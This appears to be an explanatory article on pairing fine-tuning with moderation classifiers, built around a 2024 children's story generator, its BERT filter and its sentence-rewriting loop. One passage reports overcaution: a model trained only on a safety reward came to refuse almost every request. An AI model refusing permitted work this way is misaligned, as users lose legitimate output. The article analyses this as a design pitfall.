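# Combining Fine-Tuning with a Moderation Classifier in Text Generation

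## The parts of the pipeline and where a classifier can act

Fine-tuning and moderation classifiers are two ways of keeping a language model's output within the rules of a particular setting. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of the text a developer wants. A moderation classifier is a separate model, or a small add-on to the first one, that scores how likely a text is to break a content policy. Many systems use both. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which announces a classifier that anyone can download, OpenAI says it trains its models to respond safely and adds further layers to detect unsafe inputs and outputs.

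*Contextual Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Classifier-Driven Content Moderation for Text Generation* (Punnaivanam and Velvizhy, 2024) applies fine-tuning and a moderation classifier to children's stories. In such a system, the generator is the language model that writes the text, and a text is unsafe when it breaches the policy in force. Which texts are unsafe depends heavily on the audience. In one story, a ten-year-old goes into a forest at dusk to prove her bravery, hears whispers and loses her way. Her father finds her and leads her out, but Punnaivanam and Velvizhy still class the story as unsuitable.

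### How a generator writes, and what fine-tuning changes

A generator produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. After "The twins crept into the cave and saw a", the token "light" might have a probability of 0.2, "bear" 0.05 and "skeleton" 0.002.

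This procedure never checks the story as a whole, and small risks add up over a long text. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning the story in an unsafe direction, a 500-token story will become unsafe about 5% of the time.

Supervised fine-tuning shifts these probabilities. The training data consist of pairs: a prompt x and a target text y, made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The training procedure adjusts the generator's weights, the numbers inside the network, so as to reduce the loss

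L = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here P is the probability that the generator assigns to the next token of the target, given the prompt and the target's earlier tokens. With natural logarithms, a target token at probability 0.05 adds 3.0 to the loss. If training raises its probability to 0.5, it adds only 0.7. Training on many pairs makes the generator more likely to produce the vocabulary, plots and tone of the examples. But the formula has no term for what a story should leave out. "Skeleton" becomes less likely only indirectly, because the probabilities must sum to one and those of other tokens have risen.

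Updating every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which uses less. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA instead of W. B starts at zero, so the generator's behavior is unchanged when training begins. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while low-rank adaptation adjusts 65,536 if the shorter side of B and A is 8.

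On OpenAI's GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Quality on their tests matched or beat that of full fine-tuning. After training, a developer can permanently add BA into W, and generation runs no slower than before. A company can also keep one base model and swap in a different small file for each setting. *LoRA* is old for the field, but the method is still widely used, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) points to a growing stock of ready-made modules that anyone can download.

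Contextual fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning on examples from one setting, each paired with a prompt that supplies its context. In an invented example for children's stories, the prompt might ask for a story about Mina and Tomas with the themes of rain, gardens and sharing, and the target would be a complete story in which the two lend their umbrella to a neighbor whose garden has flooded. Punnaivanam and Velvizhy generated their prompts with a program that extracted frequent words and character names from each story and put up to five themes and three names into a template. The loss is the standard one for supervised fine-tuning, which is what the body of their paper mostly calls this step. *Teaching LLMs How to Learn with Contextual Fine-Tuning* (Choi, Asif and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a different technique, which places a study instruction, such as advice to concentrate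 on core principles, before each medical or financial text that the model is learning.

### What a moderation classifier returns

The simplest classifiers return one number, while others give a more detailed judgment. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company's free moderation model gives an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. Much recent work uses guard models, which are moderation classifiers built from language models and released for general use. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes one that returns 14 scores between 0 and 1. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes another that returns a category and one of three labels (safe, controversial or unsafe), since policies differ over borderline material.

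A language model can also write out an analysis before its verdict. This helps a human reviewer, but the verdict can still be wrong. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Content Moderation*, gave GPT-4 a question about how to respond to a colleague's racist remarks. GPT-4's analysis correctly described the questioner as wanting to solve the problem, but its verdict was still "Discrimination or Insult".

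To act on a score, a developer needs a threshold, the score above which the system treats a text as unsafe. Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 scores 100 stories, of which 20 are actually unsafe.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe stories | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Acceptable stories | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags (18 of 20, or 90%). The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable texts that it flags (8 of 80, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe (18 of 26, or 69%). If the developer raises the threshold to 0.8, the classifier might flag 14 unsafe texts and 2 acceptable ones. Recall would then fall to 70% and the false alarm rate to 2.5%, while precision would rise to 88%.

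Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 90% in the table. It is a poor guide because a classifier that never flagged anything would still reach 80%. It also doesn't show which kind of mistake a classifier makes. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 54% and flagged 85% of the harmless items, so a children's publisher using it would lose most of its good stories. OLMo-2-7B had an accuracy of 68% but missed 54% of the harmful items, so a publisher using it would print many of the bad stories.

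Changing a classifier's threshold raises or lowers recall and false alarms together, so a fair comparison fixes one of them. Ovalle and colleagues allowed each classifier to flag at most 5% of safe items and measured recall. Their own classifier caught 93.2% of harmful responses, and the next best open model caught 65.7%.

### Four places for the classifier

A developer can use the same classifier on the training data, as a training signal, on each next token or on the finished text. *RSafe* (2025) divides the options similarly but more coarsely, into filtering pretraining data, further training on human preferences, and filtering the output. A request from Punnaivanam and Velvizhy can illustrate all four uses of the classifier. They asked for a short children's story about two siblings who look for a magical flower that spreads love and joy, but the draft they show contains vengeful spirits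 and creatures with glowing eyes.

A classifier can act on the training data, before anyone asks for the flower story. The developer collects stories for fine-tuning, including some quest tales with vengeful spirits. The classifier scores each story, and the developer drops those above the threshold or sends them to a human reader. The generator then learns what a quest looks like from gentler examples. This filtering happens once and adds no work when the generator answers a request, but the generator can learn to imitate any frightening tale that the classifier misses.

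**As a training signal.** During training, the generator writes its own drafts, perhaps eight versions of the flower story. The classifier scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the drafts that score as safe more likely and the rest less likely. This adds a direct penalty for unsafe text, which the fine-tuning formula lacks. However, the generator can also score well by refusing to write any story, because a refusal is safe. When the Qwen Team trained a small model with safety as the only reward, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% on a test made up mostly of harmful requests.

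**Guided decoding** leaves the generator's weights unchanged and uses the classifier's scores to adjust the probabilities of each next token. Say the flower story has reached "Behind the flower stood a", and the generator gives "fairy" a probability of 0.3, "spirit" 0.3 and all other tokens 0.4. The classifier rates the story as 30% likely to be acceptable if the next token is "spirit" and 90% likely otherwise. Multiplying the generator's probabilities by these scores and rescaling the results to sum to one cuts the probability of "spirit" from 0.3 to 0.125.

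*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes the advantage of intervening during generation as real-time moderation without extensive retraining. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) notes that such methods usually require extra computation for every text and cause some loss of usefulness. A milder variant monitors the text without altering any probabilities. For example, one version of Qwen3Guard scores each token as it arrives, so the system can stop a story partway through.

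**On the finished text.** An output filter scores the complete flower story before the user sees it. If the score is above the threshold, the system can block the story, replace it with a new one (resampling), or send the flagged passages back to a generator for rewriting, as Punnaivanam and Velvizhy do. OpenAI can return scores with the generated text in a single call, but the model still generates normally, and the developer has to check the scores before showing anything. Even a refusal can trigger a flag, according to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, so flags at this point need some care.

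Many systems also run an input filter, which checks the user's request before the generator answers. It would not have helped here, because the request for a flower that spreads joy was harmless and the generator added the vengeful spirits itself.

Classifiers in the first two places change the generator's weights, so changing the policy requires retraining the generator. In the last two, the developer can adjust a threshold within hours, but the classifier adds computation and delay to every request.

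### Why developers combine the two methods

Fine-tuning changes what a generator tends to write but guarantees nothing about any single output. *RSafe* notes that even models with safety training can fail when a prompt is adversarial or unlike the training data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken a generator's existing safety training. A filter checks every output but cannot make the generator write better. If half of all drafts are unsafe, resampling only produces more drafts from the same generator. A filter also passes a dull or muddled story as long as it breaks no rule.

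This example uses invented numbers to show how much fine-tuning and the classifier each contribute. Suppose there are 10,000 story requests, and the original generator writes unsafe stories for 10% of them and the fine-tuned one for 2%. The classifier is the one from the table, with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

| | Unsafe stories that reach readers | Unsafe stories blocked | Acceptable stories blocked |
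|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 100 | 900 | 900 |
| Fine-tuning only | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 20 | 180 | 980 |

The combination lets through a fifth as many unsafe stories as the filter alone, but the number of safe stories blocked (last column) hardly changes. The share of blocked stories that are unsafe falls from half with the original generator to about 16% with the fine-tuned one, because unsafe stories have become rare while the false alarm rate has stayed the same. The better the fine-tuning works, the larger the share of blocked stories that are safe, so a threshold that suited the original generator may be too strict for the fine-tuned one.

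The figure of 20 is probably optimistic. It assumes that the filter catches the same share of unsafe stories after fine-tuning as before, but the unsafe stories that remain after fine-tuning may well be the subtle ones. The assumption is weakest when the same classifier selects the training data and filters the output. If it missed a certain kind of frightening scene in the training data, the generator has learned to write such scenes, and the classifier will miss them in the output too.

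## A complete example: a children's story generator from 2024

Punnaivanam and Velvizhy picked their training stories by hand, so they used a classifier only on finished drafts. They fine-tuned three generators, trained the classifier to separate suitable stories from unsuitable ones, and had the generator rewrite any story the classifier flagged. Fine-tuning mostly made the output more like the stories in their collection, and rewriting undid part of that gain. We don't know whether either step made the stories safer, because they didn't report how many were unsuitable.

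### Training the generators

The collection held 515 stories from Kaggle (a site for sharing datasets), GitHub and other websites. The program that built the prompts treated capitalized words as character names. This crude rule would find "Emma" in the story about the girl lost in the forest, but it might also pick "Whispering" and "Woods" from the forest's name, the Whispering Woods.

The generators were LLaMA 2, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B-Beta, open models from 2023 with about 7 billion weights each. Current models write far better, so the comparison between stages matters more than the scores. Zephyr is a version of Mistral that other developers had already trained to follow instructions, which probably explains why it scored best before fine-tuning.

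Punnaivanam and Velvizhy used low-rank adaptation on the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones. They trained between 311 and 352 million weights per model, about 8% of the total they list, on a single graphics card. They updated the weights after every four stories and went through the collection up to six times. With four-fifths of the stories in the training set, that comes to only about 620 updates. They used the remaining fifth to help decide when to stop training.

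Two details complicate the results. LLaMA's training examples stopped at 1,024 tokens, while the other two models' examples could be up to 2,048, so LLaMA may have missed the endings of longer stories. The researchers also say they converted the stories to lowercase and removed punctuation. A generator trained on such text would tend to write without capitals or full stops, but the story they print has both, so this description probably doesn't match the data they used.

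### The classifier

The classifier is built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT reads a passage in both directions and represents it as numbers that other software can use, but it isn't designed to write text. Punnaivanam and Velvizhy added a small layer with two outputs, "suitable" and "unsuitable", and trained the combined model on labeled stories from a set of 500. They compared it with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and with a hybrid of the two.

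| Classifier | Unsuitable stories flagged | Suitable stories passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97% | 62% | 92% |
| Random forest | 96% | 46% | 89% |
| Hybrid | 99% | 23% | 89% |

BERT's recall is 97%, but its false alarm rate is 38%. Accuracy barely reflects these false alarms because most of the test stories were unsuitable. The published figures for all three classifiers fit a test set of about 102 stories, of which 13 were suitable. With those counts, labeling every story "unsuitable" would have given an accuracy of 87%.

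BERT would then have passed 8 of the 13 suitable stories. With so few stories, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 82%. The reported precision of 95% would also fall if most drafts were acceptable.

Punnaivanam and Velvizhy defend the false alarms as a cautious choice for an audience of children. That is reasonable up to a point, since a wrongly flagged story gets rewritten and the child still has something to read. But the system will rewrite many good stories, so the quality of what children read depends heavily on how rewriting changes them.

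### The rewriting loop

The study describes the loop in two ways. In the overview, the classifier judges a whole draft and tells the generator which elements to change. But this classifier returns only two probabilities, so it has no means of explaining a verdict. The pseudocode sets out a procedure that it could actually carry out:

1. Split the story into sentences.
2. Score each sentence, and flag it unless the probability of "suitable" is above a threshold such as 0.5.
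3. Send each flagged sentence to the generator with a request such as "Reframe the following sentence to make it suitable for children".
4. Put the new sentences in place of the old ones and score the story again.
5. Repeat until every sentence passes.

The sample request includes the flagged sentence but not the rest of the story, so the rewrite can easily break the plot. In the flower story, the father warns the twins about vengeful spirits and later gives them a protective amulet. If the generator removes the spirits without seeing the later sentence, the amulet no longer has a purpose.

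A larger problem is that a story has to pass many separate checks. Suppose each acceptable sentence has a 95% chance of passing, independently of the others. A story of 20 acceptable sentences then has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of passing unchanged. The loop would needlessly change something in the other 64% of these stories. For such a story to pass 95% of the time, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one acceptable sentence in 390.

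This estimate is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that false alarms occur independently across sentences. Sentences in one story share characters and a tone, so false alarms probably cluster in some stories. More clean stories would then pass without any sentence being flagged, even with the same average false-alarm rate per sentence.

The actual rate per sentence is unknown. Punnaivanam and Velvizhy trained the classifier and reported its results only on whole stories, so the 62% doesn't apply to single sentences. They also mention combining BERT's output with features such as story length and word count. If the final classifier used those features, it would score a single sentence as if it were an extremely short story.

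An experiment on a related problem suggests that the mismatch can be serious. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained classifiers on complete chatbot answers and then ran them on unfinished ones, checking again after each new token. The share of harmless answers that passed fell from 93% to 63% for their largest model, but only from 97% to 91% for ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT.

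These classifiers read the beginnings of answers, while the story classifier reads isolated sentences, so the numbers don't apply to it directly. But Li and colleagues also showed that training with labels for individual tokens as well as whole answers can fix the problem. A model trained this way, the same size as their largest, passed 98% of harmless answers. A developer who wants a classifier to judge sentences should probably label sentences too.

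Checking sentences separately can also miss stories that are unsuitable as a whole, because each sentence could pass on its own. The study's list of unsuitable content includes moral ambiguity, overly complex narratives and the absence of positive role models, and the absence of a role model can only be judged from the whole story. In the forest story, "Her flashlight flickered" is harmless by itself and becomes frightening only because a child is alone in the dark and something is whispering her name.

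Finally, the loop has no limit on attempts. If rewritten sentences also pass 95% of the time, this rarely matters, because about 95% of clean 20-sentence stories would need at most one round of rewriting. But the classifier may flag every new version of a sentence, and then the loop never ends. A working system needs a maximum number of attempts and a plan for what to do if the last one fails.

### What happened to the scores

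The researchers measured quality with scores that compare the generated stories with human-written ones, called references. For example, the reference might be "The twins shared the bread" and the generator might write "The twins ate the bread".

- ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the output. Here it is four out of five, or 0.8.
- ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighboring words. Two of the four pairs match, so it is 0.5.
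- ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. "The twins the bread" is four words out of five, or 0.8.
- METEOR also counts words with the same stem or meaning, and it penalizes missing words more than extra ones.
- BERTScore represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its context, and measures how similar these are in the two texts. "Ate" would therefore get partial credit for "shared".

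| Generator | Stage | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | Untuned | 0.2981 | 0.0632 | 0.1851 | 0.2799 | 0.8442 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.3617 | 0.0778 | 0.1921 | 0.3184 | 0.8698 |
| | Rewritten | 0.3105 | 0.0575 | 0.1818 | 0.2669 | 0.8554 |
| Mistral | Untuned | 0.3185 | 0.0597 | 0.1930 | 0.2918 | 0.8521 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.4785 | 0.1532 | 0.2715 | 0.4455 | 0.8992 |
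| | Rewritten | 0.4487 | 0.1113 | 0.2186 | 0.4098 | 0.8864 |
| Zephyr | Untuned | 0.3908 | 0.1147 | 0.2110 | 0.3602 | 0.8758 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.4466 | 0.1138 | 0.1964 | 0.4154 | 0.8797 |
| | Rewritten | 0.4285 | 0.0926 | 0.1977 | 0.3963 | 0.8751 |

These values come from the study's results table, which differs from the study's text in a few places. For example, according to the text, ROUGE-L fell for all three models after rewriting, but in the table Zephyr's score rose slightly.

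Mistral gained the most from fine-tuning. Its ROUGE-2 score rose from 0.0597 to 0.1532, but rewriting then lowered it to 0.1113, erasing 45% of the gain. Rewriting also erased two-thirds of Mistral's ROUGE-L gain.

LLaMA did worse, and its rewritten stories scored below those of the untuned model on ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and METEOR. Fine-tuning hardly improved Zephyr's BERTScore and lowered its ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores. After rewriting, all three scores were lower than the untuned model's.

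Part of the fall may be due to shorter text. The study's ROUGE formulas divide by the length of the reference, so cutting words from a story can lower its score but never raise it. But the averages may understate the loss in the stories that were altered. Punnaivanam and Velvizhy don't say whether the "rewritten" rows include stories that passed unchanged. If those rows do include them, and the loop altered only half of the stories, the average loss in an altered story was twice what the table shows.

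BERTScore needs particular care because its raw values fall in a narrow range. *BERTScore* (2019), which introduced the measure, therefore proposes subtracting b, the average score of randomly paired sentences, and dividing the result by 1 − b. If b were 0.80, Mistral's rise from 0.85 to 0.90 would become a rise from 0.25 to 0.50.

The bunching also appears in recent work. *What Comes Next?* (2026) tested 32 configurations of story-generating systems. BERTScore ranged only from 8.02 to 9.08 on a ten-point scale, while scores from a language model judge ranged from 3.30 to 9.39.

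Punnaivanam and Velvizhy also report beating four earlier systems, but this comparison means little because the earlier scores come from different story-writing tasks with different references. They also use Mistral's BERTScore from before rewriting and its METEOR score from after it.

### The flower story before and after

The study includes both versions of the flower story. In the draft, an old poet sends his twins on the search and gives them a map and the amulet. Most of the danger is in three of the draft's 38 sentences, which mention the spirits, the creatures with glowing eyes, and Cupid's warning that anyone who misuses the flower is doomed. The twins bring the flower home, and their father puts it in a vase for everyone to admire.

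The rewritten version has eight sentences. A boy and a girl find the flower after a long journey, their father makes a potion from it, the townspeople drink it, and everyone is happy. The rewrite removes the spirits, along with the map, the amulet, Cupid and every obstacle on the way, so it reads more like a summary than a story. It fits the request better in one respect, since the prompt asked how the siblings transform their town. But the potion wasn't in the original, and some parents may not like a story in which a drink fills a whole town with love.

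The sentence-by-sentence loop is very unlikely to have produced this version. It would have replaced only the flagged sentences, but no sentence of the draft remains word for word. More likely, the generator retold the whole story at once. Punnaivanam and Velvizhy give no classifier scores for either version, so a reader can't tell which sentences, if any, the classifier flagged.

A typical rewrite probably changed the story less. Mistral's average ROUGE-1 score fell by only 6%, and it would have fallen much further if most stories had shrunk this much. But checking every sentence favors short stories. At the 95% pass rate assumed earlier, a story of 38 acceptable sentences would pass 14% of the time, and a story of eight would pass 66% of the time. A generator that shortens whatever it rewrites will therefore tend to pass in fewer attempts, even if the shorter story is no safer.

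### Why overlap with a reference measures neither safety nor quality

If a generator copied a gentle reference story exactly and then added a paragraph in which a wolf eats the children, all three ROUGE scores would be 1.0 by the study's formulas, because the output would still contain every word of the reference. A charming story with a different plot would score far lower, even though the reference is only one of many good stories that the same prompt can lead to.

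The researchers attribute the lower scores after rewriting to the stories becoming more suitable. If they are right, a story can become safer while its score falls, so a higher score is not evidence of safety. The scores could still be indirect evidence of safety if output that resembles the collection is gentler, which is possible because the researchers chose every story in it for its suitability. In that case, the lower scores would suggest that rewriting made the stories less safe.

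Overlap scores are weak measures of a single story's quality and somewhat better for comparing systems. For *OpenMEVA*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) collected human ratings of 2,000 machine-written stories. BERTScore's correlation with those ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, was 0.13 on five-sentence stories and 0.03 on longer ones. The correlation for BLEU, an older word-overlap measure similar to ROUGE, was slightly below zero on both.

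*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) tested 72 automatic measures on stories from ten systems. Most had weak or moderate correlations with human ratings of individual stories. Averaging over each system's stories gave higher correlations, and the paper concluded that the measures could compare whole systems with reasonable accuracy, but it still strongly advised using human ratings.

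Both studies used generators that are now very old, but newer papers still make the criticism. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) says that BLEU and METEOR correlate poorly with human judgments and that BERTScore is better but still unreliable for stories. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) makes a similar point about long texts in general. In *What Comes Next?*, however, BERTScore and the language-model judge ranked the 32 configurations fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.70.

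Mistral's large gain from fine-tuning therefore probably reflects better stories on average. But Guan and colleagues warn that human readers can find a system clearly worse even when its BERTScore is slightly higher, so Zephyr's rise from 0.8758 to 0.8797 is almost no evidence that its stories improved.

### Missing comparisons

The most important missing figure is the share of unsuitable stories at each stage. The study's own classifier couldn't measure this for the rewritten stories, because the loop ends only when every sentence passes, so the final failure rate is always zero by that measure, whatever the stories contain. Measuring it properly would take human readers or a second classifier that wasn't used in the rewriting.

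The design also makes it hard to tell which part of the pipeline helped. The researchers never ran the classifier and the loop on an untuned generator, so fine-tuning may have added little to safety once the loop was in place. They also didn't try resampling, which might have kept more of the plot because each new draft would be a complete story.

Punnaivanam and Velvizhy did collect evidence that could have answered part of this. Six PhD scholars rated stories from 1 to 5 on simplicity of language, suitability for children, deceptiveness, structure and creativity. But the study reports only how well the six agreed, as a kappa of 0.61, which doesn't show whether they thought the stories were good or bad. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If chance alone would make two raters agree 20% of the time, a kappa of 0.61 means they agreed about 69% of the time.

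Later studies report more direct measurements. *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026) reports average ratings of suitability for children, and even human-written stories scored only 3.95 out of 5. *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs* (Shen, Gilda and colleagues, 2026) scores the toxicity of its generated stories but has no expert ratings. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) uses a rubric based on developmental psychology to score chatbots' answers to questions from children aged 7 to 11.

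## Choosing a moderation classifier and setting its threshold

A classifier can't be more consistent than the labels it learns from or the policy it applies, and "suitable for children" is too vague a standard for labeling. One editor might reject the story of the girl lost in the forest because a ten-year-old is alone and afraid, while another accepts it because her father finds her. If both label training stories, the classifier learns from contradictory examples, and a better model or threshold won't fix that. So a developer should write the policy before comparing classifiers.

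### Turning a vague rule into labels

A usable policy splits the rule into categories and settles the borderline cases in each. Here is part of an invented one for readers aged five to eight:

| Category | Acceptable | Borderline case and ruling | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | A strange noise turns out to be the cat | A child is lost at dusk: acceptable if help arrives in the same scene | A child is alone with a threat that nobody explains or removes |
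| Violence | Two bears argue over honey | A farmer chases off a wolf with a broom: acceptable if nobody is hurt | A wolf eats a character |
| Dangerous examples | Twins bake with their grandmother | Twins drink a magic potion: acceptable only if a parent gives it to them | A child plays with matches and nothing goes wrong |

The forest story shows a gap even here, because help arrives but nobody explains the whispers. A developer who finds a case like this adds a ruling for it.

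Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used graded categories of this kind for an early OpenAI moderation model, described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They divided violence into neutral depictions, threats or support for violence, and extremely graphic violence, and treated only the last two as unsafe. They found that subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement between labelers. They also warned that their policy counts "I will kill you" as violence, although the line may be fine in fiction. Borrowed categories can also be too coarse. *LionGuard 2* (2025) has a "Not for minors" level for sexual content but no levels for violence, so its labels couldn't distinguish the farmer's broom from the hungry wolf.

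More detailed definitions can make labels more consistent. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, compared one-paragraph definitions with much longer documents. Their document on harassment has over 300 lines of required elements, decision rules, boundary notes and worked examples. Six language models applied both versions to about 1,200 real chatbot conversations per category. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether a conversation contained harassing material in 47 of every 1,000 conversations when using the paragraph, and in 1.5 of every 1,000 when using the long document. The improvement came from explicit exclusions, including one for fiction with no real target.

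Human labelers made less use of the detail than language models did. Three people who read the long document on nonviolent crime disagreed with one another on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, while three language models disagreed on 84. The people tended to assign each conversation to a single category, even when several applied. On harassment, the people and the models had almost the same rate of disagreement, at 43 and 38 per 1,000.

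Agreement between models doesn't prove that their labels are right, since they can make the same mistake. Ovalle and colleagues labeled their training data with a jury of language models, which matched the majority vote of three human labelers on only 83% of responses. Small models may also fail to apply the exclusions. GPT-5.4 Nano was stricter than Opus in 93% of their disagreements, partly because it mistook fictional characters for real targets, which would be a serious problem in a story filter.

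A sensible routine is to have models from different companies label a few hundred drafts, write a ruling for each real disagreement, and repeat. People should still label a sample themselves, especially near the borderlines. Labeling errors will remain. To find them, Markov and colleagues split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to check the other half's labels. They then audited a sample of the disputed labels, and if more than 30% of the sample was wrong, they relabeled every disputed item.

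### Kinds of classifier

| Kind | How it reaches a verdict | Labels needed | Cost per text | How to change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained classifier | Maps the text straight to scores | Thousands from the setting | Low | Relabel and retrain |
| General guard model | Applies categories learned from a huge mixed collection | A test sample | Low to moderate | Adjust thresholds; retrain for new categories |
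| Policy-reading guard | Compares the text with a written policy | A test sample | High if it reasons first | Edit the policy |
| Probe | Scores the generator's internal numbers | Thousands, run through the generator | Almost none | Relabel and refit |
| Example library | Compares the text with similar labeled examples | A large initial set, then a few per change | Moderate | Add or remove examples |

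Small classifiers can do very well on the categories they have seen. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) compared a model of 300 million weights with one of 7 billion. On one test set, the small model had an F1 score of 79% and the large one 74%, where F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). But on OpenAI's moderation test set, the final version of the small classifier scored only 62%, against 81% for the best earlier system. The researchers suspect that their training data lacked several of that test set's categories. This is less of a problem for a publisher that labels its training data under the same policy it applies to live texts.

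A publisher without thousands of labels can use a larger model to generate them. Arif and colleagues trained KIDGuardLlama to copy DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratings of answers to children's questions. KIDGuardLlama matched DeepSeek's rating 80% of the time and was within one level of it 96% of the time. It also copies DeepSeek's mistakes, and these figures count those as agreement.

A developer can use a general guard model without training it, but the model applies a policy that someone else wrote. Qwen3Guard, which the Qwen Team trained on 1.19 million examples, has no category for frightening scenes, so it would probably not flag the forest story. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that adding a category to such a guard requires relabeling or retraining.

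Qwen3Guard allows one adjustment, a choice between a strict mode that counts "controversial" texts as unsafe and a loose mode that counts them as safe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the largest version scored an F1 of 91% in strict mode and 76% in loose mode on one set of prompts, but 69% and 81% on another. The weights were identical, so the reversal comes from the test sets' different policies on what counts as unsafe. A published score therefore partly measures how closely a guard's policy matches the test's.

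**Guard models that take a policy as input** avoid this mismatch. With gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, the developer supplies the policy with each text, and the model reasons about it before giving a verdict. OpenAI recommends this model when a domain is highly nuanced, labeled samples are scarce and speed matters less than an explained verdict. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform it on complex risks.

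Long policies seem to work best when split into parts. In *SafePyramid* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard did much better when it judged one rule at a time than when it had to apply a whole policy. Berlin and Swanda's results fit this. They gave the models one category's document at a time, and the 20-billion-weight gpt-oss-safeguard was about as consistent as much larger models on most categories. This approach requires a separate check for each category. Performance also varies with the policy. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that reads a policy and uses it to judge records of AI agents' behavior. Its 4-billion-weight version was right on 89% of cases in one benchmark and 72% in another.

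A **probe** adds almost no computation because it reuses what the generator has already computed. *Legilimens* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes the numbers that a generator's last layer computes as it produces its final token. Those numbers, 4,096 of them in LLaMA 2, reflect both the request and the answer. A network of three small layers uses them to classify the text, and only this network needs training. It took 0.003 milliseconds per text, against 30 for a separate 7-billion-weight classifier, and was nearly as accurate on a standard set of chatbot answers (88% against 89.5%).

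Ovalle and colleagues fitted probes at every layer of a 32-layer model, and layer 18 beat the final layer on both requests and responses, so the final layer may not be the best one to probe. A probe also requires access to the generator's internals, which rules out most commercial models. If the probe has to score text from elsewhere, such as stories collected for fine-tuning, the generator must first process that text, which removes most of the savings in compute.

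*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents a classifier that a developer can update without retraining. For each new text, the system retrieves the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones from a library, and a fine-tuned language model uses all four to classify the text. On one unfamiliar set of prompts for image generators, adding up to 1,691 examples to the library raised the average precision across recall levels from 0.23 to 0.79. The new examples came from the same collections as the test prompts, so this was a favorable case. The method still suits the way policies grow, because an editor who rules on the forest story can add it to the library the same day.

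### Current accuracy

Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, compared guards on six English test sets of chatbot responses.

| Guard | Weights (billions) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 | 83.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 4 | 83.6% |
| Shieldstral | 3 | 82.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | 80.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 70.5% |

Size clearly isn't decisive. HaloGuard's score is somewhat inflated, because its developers studied its errors on these same test sets when they designed its second round of training. Of 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version, they attributed 19% to wrong labels in the test sets and 18% to policy disagreements, rather than to failures of the guard.

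Classifiers with similar F1 scores can also perform very differently at the thresholds developers use. On Ovalle and colleagues' test of user requests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had an F1 of 88.5% and their own Iris Content Guard had 88.8%. With thresholds set so that each flagged at most 5% of safe requests, DeepSeek caught 47% of the harmful ones and Iris caught 79%. None of these tests uses children's stories, so a developer can use the figures to draw up a shortlist but not to make the final choice.

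### Why most flags can be wrong

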